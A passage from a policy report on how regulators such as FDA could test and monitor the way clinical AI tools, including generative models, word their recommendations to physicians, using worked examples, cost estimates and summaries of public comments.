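The instruction increases correct decisions by 3.25 per 100 patients at 95% accuracy but reduces them by 3.75 per 100 at 75% accuracy. A ban would therefore protect patients at the lower accuracy but lose the gain at the higher one.

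The break-even point can vary widely within the uncertainty of a real study. If the gain were between 2 and 8 points and the loss between 20 and 40, the model could need to be anywhere from 71% to 95% accurate for the instruction to be worthwhile. A maker whose model is 88% accurate therefore couldn't rely on the central estimate of 86%.

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 70 and 80% of older patients. With the original invented numbers, showing its recommendation as an instruction would help the younger group by 1.5 points and harm the older group by 2. The developer could show the instruction only for younger patients, which neither a ban nor blanket permission would encourage.

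The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the harm from a decision spoiled by wrong advice is twice the benefit from a decision improved by right advice, the break-even point rises to 60 ÷ 65, or about 92%. That weight can't be determined from the experiment, so the regulator and its medical advisers have to set it.

### Policy options and their costs

A required test is one of several policies, and they can work together.

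| Policy | What it involves | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of display choices | The maker reports which displays it considered, what it tested and why it chose one | Staff time | A maker that tested nothing can admit it and carry on |
| Standard format | The maker uses a display that the regulator specifies | Redesign, and the regulator's own research | A poor format spreads to every product |
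| Required test for high-risk uses | The maker runs a randomized comparison before sale | Clinicians' time, case preparation and delay | The decisions are simulated |
| Monitoring after launch | Hospitals record responses to the tool and review charts | Continuing staff time | Patients may come to harm before anyone notices |

Disclosure is the least burdensome option and would fit into existing submissions. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies report their design decisions and test results for patient information, including unsuccessful versions. A regulator that received such reports for clinical AI would at least learn whether a maker had tested presenting a recommendation as a percentage, found it safer than an instruction, and sold the version with the instruction anyway. Companies might respond by not testing, unless the regulator treated a missing test as a weakness in the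 application.

A standard format can prevent some known problems. In one study from the same review, patients taking statins estimated the chance of a side effect at 34% on average when it was described as "common", compared with 8% when they saw the equivalent number. Physicians may interpret "elevated stroke risk" more accurately, but requiring such a flag to include the figure would add little burden. This requirement would also be easier to defend on free-speech grounds than a ban on instructions.

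Standardizing the whole screen would be riskier, as the poor result for the Commission's model leaflet suggests. Yang and colleagues favor a fixed core that companies can adapt with evidence. For the stroke tool, the core might be the number, its time frame and any important missing data, and the maker could choose the rest.

Even rules about presentation cost money. FDA estimated the cost of its advertising standards at about $31 million a year across the drug industry (range $15 million to $47 million). It described the benefits but did not quantify them.

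If the required test for one product takes 112 physicians an hour and a half each, at an assumed $200 an hour, their fees come to $33,600. Preparing the cases, paying the panel and analyzing the data could cost several times as much. The total is affordable for a tool used on hundreds of thousands of patients but may be too much for a small company or a hospital that built its own model.

The FDA's naloxone study suggests a way to share the expense of testing. A public body could build a library of stroke cases, write the reference display and arrange a panel once for all developers. Each developer would then add its own outputs and recruit physicians. The library would need new cases from time to time, or developers would start designing for the test.

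A regulator could also limit the test to uses where a mistake matters most. It might identify them using the approach in FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which ties risk to both how directive the output is and how severe the harm could be. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a non-directive risk score for a future cardiovascular event with telling a patient to seek emergency care. FDA notes that there may be a continuum between them.

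Directiveness is a poor trigger for the test because it lies on a continuum. A maker could avoid the test by writing "consider an anticoagulant" or by showing a percentage next to a pre-filled order. Severity of harm is harder to disguise, so the regulator could require a test whenever wrong advice could kill or seriously injure a patient, and use directiveness to decide how large the test should be. A tool that reorders routine reminders could then be exempt.

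In the United States, the FDA could ask for the test when it reviews a device, but Congress would have to change the law to cover excluded software such as the ranked list.

### When a change should trigger a new test

Makers update software constantly, and requiring a new trial for each change would discourage them from fixing bad screens. Medicines regulators have already had to decide which changes need a new test. FDA may want a new comprehension study after a substantive change to a label, such as a new warning. The guidance that the Kosovo Medicines Agency uses lets European companies rely on tests of similar leaflets, though they may still have to test one difficult part, such as how the leaflet expresses the risk of side effects.

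FDA similarly lets a device maker rely on earlier human factors results when a new product's interface is the same as, or similar to, that of a product it already sells. For presentation, the regulator could publish a list of changes that need new evidence: turning a number into an instruction, adding a default order, changing the order of options, altering the number format or stated confidence, or making an alert interrupt the physician. A new logo would not need new evidence. Often, the maker could test only the changed feature instead of repeating the whole study.

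After a model update, the maker can often recalculate the overall effect without recruiting new participants, because the original test measured right and wrong advice separately. With the earlier invented figures, an instruction lowers accuracy by 0.6 points when the model is right in 84% of cases. If an update makes the model right in 90% of cases, the same instruction raises accuracy by 1.5 points.

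This shortcut assumes that physicians respond to each kind of advice as they did before, which may not be true if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. A regulator could accept the calculation for small updates and ask for a new test when the types of error change or when monitoring shows that physicians are rejecting fewer bad recommendations.

If hospitals can change a display, its maker could test the most and least directive settings it allows. This would show whether the choice of settings matters enough to restrict, though it would not guarantee that the settings in between are safe.

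### Checking the result in practice

Like the published experiments, a simulated test is a weak predictor of how often physicians will accept advice in a clinic, but it may be better at showing which display is safer. If the lack of pressure in the test makes every physician more careful by a similar amount, the display that is safer in the test will also be safer in practice. That ranking can change if the displays' effects change differently over time, for example if alert fatigue weakens only one of them.

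A maker could compare the two displays in practice by releasing the tool in stages. Hospitals would be randomly assigned to start with either the instruction or the percentage, and all would record what physicians did. Both displays would have to pass the simulated test first, so that no hospital used one already known to be dangerous.

Specialists would also have to review a sample of charts to find out which decisions were right. If the model is wrong for 10% of patients, 1,000 charts would contain about 100 wrong recommendations. If physicians accepted 30% of those, the margin of error would be about 9 points, even before allowing for differences between physicians and hospitals. A single hospital could miss a moderate difference between displays, so the maker or regulator would need to combine results from many hospitals.

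## How can a regulator test advice that generative AI words afresh each time?

A regulator can have the maker run each of many cases many times, measure how directive and confident the answers are, and show a selection of them to clinicians. FDA raised many of the relevant problems in its discussion paper of August 18, 2026, but most of the testing it describes would not show how users respond.

### Why saved outputs are not enough

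The presentation test described earlier shows each physician saved outputs in a fixed display, but generative AI writes a new answer each time. If asked three times about the 74-year-old woman, it might report a 5% stroke risk and mention anticoagulants as an option in the first answer, call them "generally indicated" in the second, and begin the third with "Start an anticoagulant." A maker that tests one saved answer therefore tests only one of the displays its product can produce.

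The wording of the question can also affect the advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages to language models without changing the clinical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or more dramatic language. The models advised patients to manage their condition at home 7% to 9% more often. Those models are old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a regulator could not detect it by testing only one wording of each question.

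Conversations are also harder to test than single replies, because each reply is another chance for an instruction to appear. A physician might ask for the stroke risk, get a percentage, and then ask what to do. If each reply has a 5% chance of containing an instruction, and the replies are independent, about 40% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real replies, however, depend on what came before, and a physician who presses for an answer will probably get an instruction sooner.

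### FDA's two axes

In its paper, filed under docket FDA-2026-N-7874, FDA asks 26 questions and leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legal authority. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it would inform future guidance. That guidance could take years. Covington points out that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later.

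The paper covers only software that is a device, and FDA does not decide in it which generative tools are devices. A chatbot that gives physicians well-explained lists of options might therefore fall outside the paper's scope under the Cures Act exclusion.

FDA's possible framework for assessing risk has two axes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the four positions on the activity axis. The last column adds the stroke example.

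| Position | What the software does | In the stroke example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Reports information, such as a risk score | "5% chance of a stroke within a year" |
| Informational, action-directing | Urges an action, such as seeking emergency care | "Start an anticoagulant" |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a health professional's supervision | Enters an order that a physician must approve |
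| Action-taking, autonomous | Acts on its own | Sends the prescription to the pharmacy |

The ranked list of treatments would fall between the first two positions. A pre-filled order form is harder to place because it could count as either strongly worded information or a supervised action.

The other axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Among actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

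### Substance over wording

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that, in FDA's view, an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend", "should" and "consider".

This does not fit well with the "to consider" wording in FDA's January guidance on decision support. By the discussion paper's reasoning, replacing "start" with "consider" would make little difference if the software still named one drug for one patient. Arnold & Porter note that the paper leaves the January policy unchanged and that the two frameworks do not match precisely. A maker could therefore choose softer wording to avoid active regulation, then find that the wording helps little if FDA actively regulates the software anyway.

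Innolitics reports it as FDA's firm position that adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" does not make an action-directing output less directive. Hall Render says it "may not", and Crowell & Moring describe FDA as still considering the question. The cautious versions suit a paper that sets no policy, but the reasoning is sound either way, because a patient told to double her insulin dose has still received that instruction if she is also told to talk to her doctor.

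FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than the same software for professionals. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong output. FDA asks a similar question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field.

The paper also covers software that decides when to send people for urgent care. It can do harm by reassuring someone who is having a heart attack, or by sending so many users to the emergency department that people stop believing it, so a maker could not pass the test just by making every answer more cautious.

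### Benchmarks for confidence and communication

FDA might evaluate a generative AI product in two stages, modeled loosely on how physicians qualify. In the first, benchmarking, the maker runs the finished product through many non-clinical tests. Innolitics lists ten elements from which makers would choose according to the product's purpose and risk.

The element on calibration treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Calibration is easy to check when the software states its confidence as a number. If it gives 200 answers with a stated confidence of 90% and 150 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Words such as "clearly" and "likely" are harder to check, because testers must first learn what probability physicians take them to mean.

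The element on communication covers coercive language and automation bias, along with empathy and whether patients can understand the output. An expert can recognize "You must start this drug today" as coercive just by reading it. But automation bias occurs in how users respond, so an expert can't detect it by reading the answers alone. A courteous, well-reasoned answer could produce more of it than a bossy one.

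Another element, on robustness, comes closest to the testing that variable wording requires. It includes repeated runs, paraphrased questions, a different order of inputs and long conversations. A maker could use these runs to check only whether the diagnosis stays the same, but recording whether a percentage in one run became an instruction in another would take little extra work.

Makers normally derive pass marks from a written specification of what the product must do. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA does not discuss how to write such a specification for software whose outputs vary, a gap that affects all ten elements. For the stroke tool, a specification might allow no more than 2% of answers to recommend an anticoagulant without mentioning bleeding.

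### Clinical confirmation

The second stage, clinical confirmation, is needed because benchmarks may not predict how a product performs in use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that common static benchmarks for generative AI in general "face validity challenges". FDA describes five approaches to this confirmation, in increasing order of rigor and patient exposure.

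| Approach | What happens | What it could reveal about presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software answers questions about real past patients | How much the wording varies |
| Shadow deployment | The software runs during live care, but clinicians do not see its output | How the wording varies for current patients |
| Standardized patient interactions | Trained actors talk to the software | Whether conversations drift toward instructions |
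| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | Whether experts consider the wording appropriate |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow the software's use in care, sometimes in a randomized trial | How users act, and the effect of wording if the study compares versions |

FDA might not require a prospective study in every case, so a maker could complete both stages without anyone observing whether a physician accepts bad advice.

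FDA does leave room for a better test. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency as suggesting that, for some products, regulators should evaluate the clinician and device "working together as a human-AI team".

Testing a model alone can give a very misleading picture of what users get from it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public in the United Kingdom. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group without them. Physicians would presumably do better, as would newer models.

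### What the comments asked for

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Respondents included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The US Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but considers them too vague to apply. Its members include device makers and developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber agrees with FDA about disclaimers but argues that makers also need to know what makes an output directive. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples.

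The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries. If a small difference in wording brought much heavier regulation, makers would design their products to avoid crossing the boundary instead of to reduce risk. American developers reportedly did something like this when FDA's 2022 guidance favored lists. The Chamber's request for objective criteria conflicts with this warning, since such criteria tend to create boundaries, but a graded measure of directiveness could partly meet both concerns.

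The Chamber opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It wants FDA to consider what happens between the output and the clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the advice. It contrasts information for a future appointment with a recommendation to change a medication immediately. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the reviewer actually checking the advice. If a nurse approves 99% of the messages within five seconds, the patient has little more protection than with no review.

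The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency". Its examples include gathering information, identifying treatments and recognizing when a patient needs more urgent care, all of which the software performs. But the Chamber also accepts that how much users rely on the software is relevant to validating it, which is a good argument for including users in the tests.

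Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is largely right for variable wording, since a developer can generate 10,000 answers overnight, while a physician sees only one answer per question and can't tell how unusual it is. A hospital that writes its own instructions for the model should still bear some responsibility, because those instructions can turn a cautious answer into a directive one.

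The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. On October 29 it also published a framework, separate from its response to FDA, on who should bear responsibility when AI contributes to clinical decisions and failures (Muoio, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, 2026). In June the AMA had adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

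Requiring physicians to oversee AI advice can conflict with holding developers responsible for it, since a developer may blame the physician who was supposed to catch the error. User testing would help settle such disputes. If 60% of physicians in a test accepted a particular kind of wrong answer, it would be hard to call a physician careless for later accepting the same kind. If only 2% accepted it, the developer would have a better defense.

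Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the device makers' trade group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its pathways for the new technology. Both groups commented after an advisory meeting in November 2024 but before FDA published the paper, so they were not responding to the two axes or the benchmarks.

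### State rules on what patients see

California has gone further than FDA in setting binding rules for how generative AI communicates with patients. Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect on January 1, 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at both the start and the end of an audio message.

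This rule covers form but not the advice itself, so a message saying "You should stop taking your anticoagulant" complies if the notice is in the right place. The law also doesn't require anyone to test whether patients who see the notice become more careful.

The law also exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. This exemption makes sense if the provider reads carefully. But if automation bias leads a physician to approve a draft with bad advice, the patient receives it without notice that AI wrote it.

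California's Assembly Bill 489, in effect since January 1, 2026, prohibits developers and deployers from using terms or phrases, in advertising or in the product itself, that falsely imply that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. Professional licensing boards can enforce it. According to RAPS, the informatics professor Peter Elkin told an FDA advisory meeting that output that seems human gives users an impression of real intelligence, whether or not there is any. A chatbot could comply with the California law by never calling itself a doctor while still sounding like one.

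### Measuring the wording

To test variable advice, the maker would first collect answers from the product as hospitals will use it, with the same settings and background instructions. The FDA similarly wants to evaluate the final product, not the foundation model alone. For each case, the maker would need to write several versions of the question and run each version several times.

Raters who don't know which answers are correct would then score directiveness. A simple scale might be:

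- **0:** reports a finding or risk only
- **1:** lists options without preferring any
- **2:** prefers one option but names alternatives
- **3:** names a single option to consider
- **4:** tells the physician to take an action

They would separately record how confident the answer sounds, whether it gives the chance of having a stroke or the chance of avoiding one, and whether it mentions a reason not to treat. The scale is a starting point, and the tester should merge the categories if physicians follow answers that score 2 as often as those that score 4.

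Scoring 600 answers at two minutes each would take each of two raters 20 hours. Another language model could score larger samples. Innolitics reports that FDA would expect such a model, like a human expert, to be independent of both the device's maker and the foundation model's developer. At an FDA meeting, agency scientist Dr. Badano said that experts are adaptable but expensive and subjective, while automated scoring needs careful oversight.

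The tester can estimate a scoring model's error rates by comparing it with human raters on a subsample, then correct its results. Suppose 10% of answers really are instructions, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5% = 13.5% of all answers. The corrected figure is (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 10%.

Adding cases is usually better than repeating the same ones. Answers to the same case tend to resemble each other, so the correction used earlier for judgments by the same physician applies here too. If the correlation between those answers is 0.5, 60 cases with ten runs each provide about as much information as 109 independent answers (600 ÷ 5.5). Spreading the 600 answers over 120 cases, with five runs each, raises that number to 200 (600 ÷ 3).

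Dangerous cases are an exception, because even a rare answer matters. If the software tells physicians to give an anticoagulant to the woman with the brain hemorrhage in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that instruction at least once. If 300 runs produce no such instruction, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but only for the versions of the question used in those runs.

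### Showing the answers to physicians

Physicians can't read thousands of answers, so the maker has to choose some. A purely random selection might contain very few answers that give instructions. It is better to sample each level of directiveness separately and weight the results by how often the product gives answers at that level. Different physicians should see different answers from each level, so that the result does not depend on how a few answers happen to be worded.

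The table shows how this would work for wrong advice, using invented figures and three broad levels.

| Wording of the wrong answer | Physicians who accept it | Share of wrong answers before an update | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| One option to consider | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Instruction | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| **All wrong answers** | | **25% accepted** | **32% accepted** |

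In this example, the update makes the software more directive but no less accurate, yet physicians would accept 7 more of every 100 wrong answers. As with the earlier shortcut for model updates, the maker could calculate this without recruiting anyone new.

Variable wording helps physicians if the software gives an instruction when it is likely to be right and a flag when it is not. In the earlier invented example, physicians follow 95% of right instructions and 60% of wrong ones, but act on 75% of right flags and 25% of wrong ones. Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases and gives instructions in 83%. If it gives those instructions at random, physicians decide correctly in 87.0% of cases. If it instead gives instructions in 90% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, physicians decide correctly in 90.5% of cases, and their acceptance of wrong advice falls from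 54% to 32%. A regulator should therefore measure how often software gives instructions separately for right and wrong answers, because the overall rate is 83% for both products.

The maker could isolate the effect of wording by having each sampled answer rewritten in the regulator's reference format. Specialists would check that the facts and the recommendation were unchanged, and physicians would be randomly assigned to read the original or the rewritten version.

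Saved answers can't respond to follow-up questions, so some physicians should also use the live product. The maker could randomly assign each of them to one of two configurations, such as one that always names alternatives and one that doesn't. Each physician would have a different conversation, which would make it harder to separate the effect of wording from that of content. But only this part of the test would show what happens when a physician asks a question like "Should I prescribe it?" after reading the first answer.

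### When the model changes after sale

A maker may not control when its product's wording changes, because the company behind the foundation model can update the model. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a medical disclaimer in 2022, but fewer than 1% did in 2025. This shows that, whether or not disclaimers achieve much, presentation can change greatly from one generation of models to the next.

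FDA asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward, including repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of real outputs. Lenz notes that FDA's device center has suggested this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to adopt it.

Part of monitoring the wording would cost little, because the maker could run the same 120 cases every week and compare the directiveness scores. If the share of wrong answers phrased as instructions rose from 10% to 30%, as in the example above, the maker would restore the old wording or run a new test with physicians. Some of the cases should stay secret or change regularly.

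Hospitals would still need the response records and chart reviews described earlier, because the weekly run would not show whether physicians had gradually stopped checking the software's answers.
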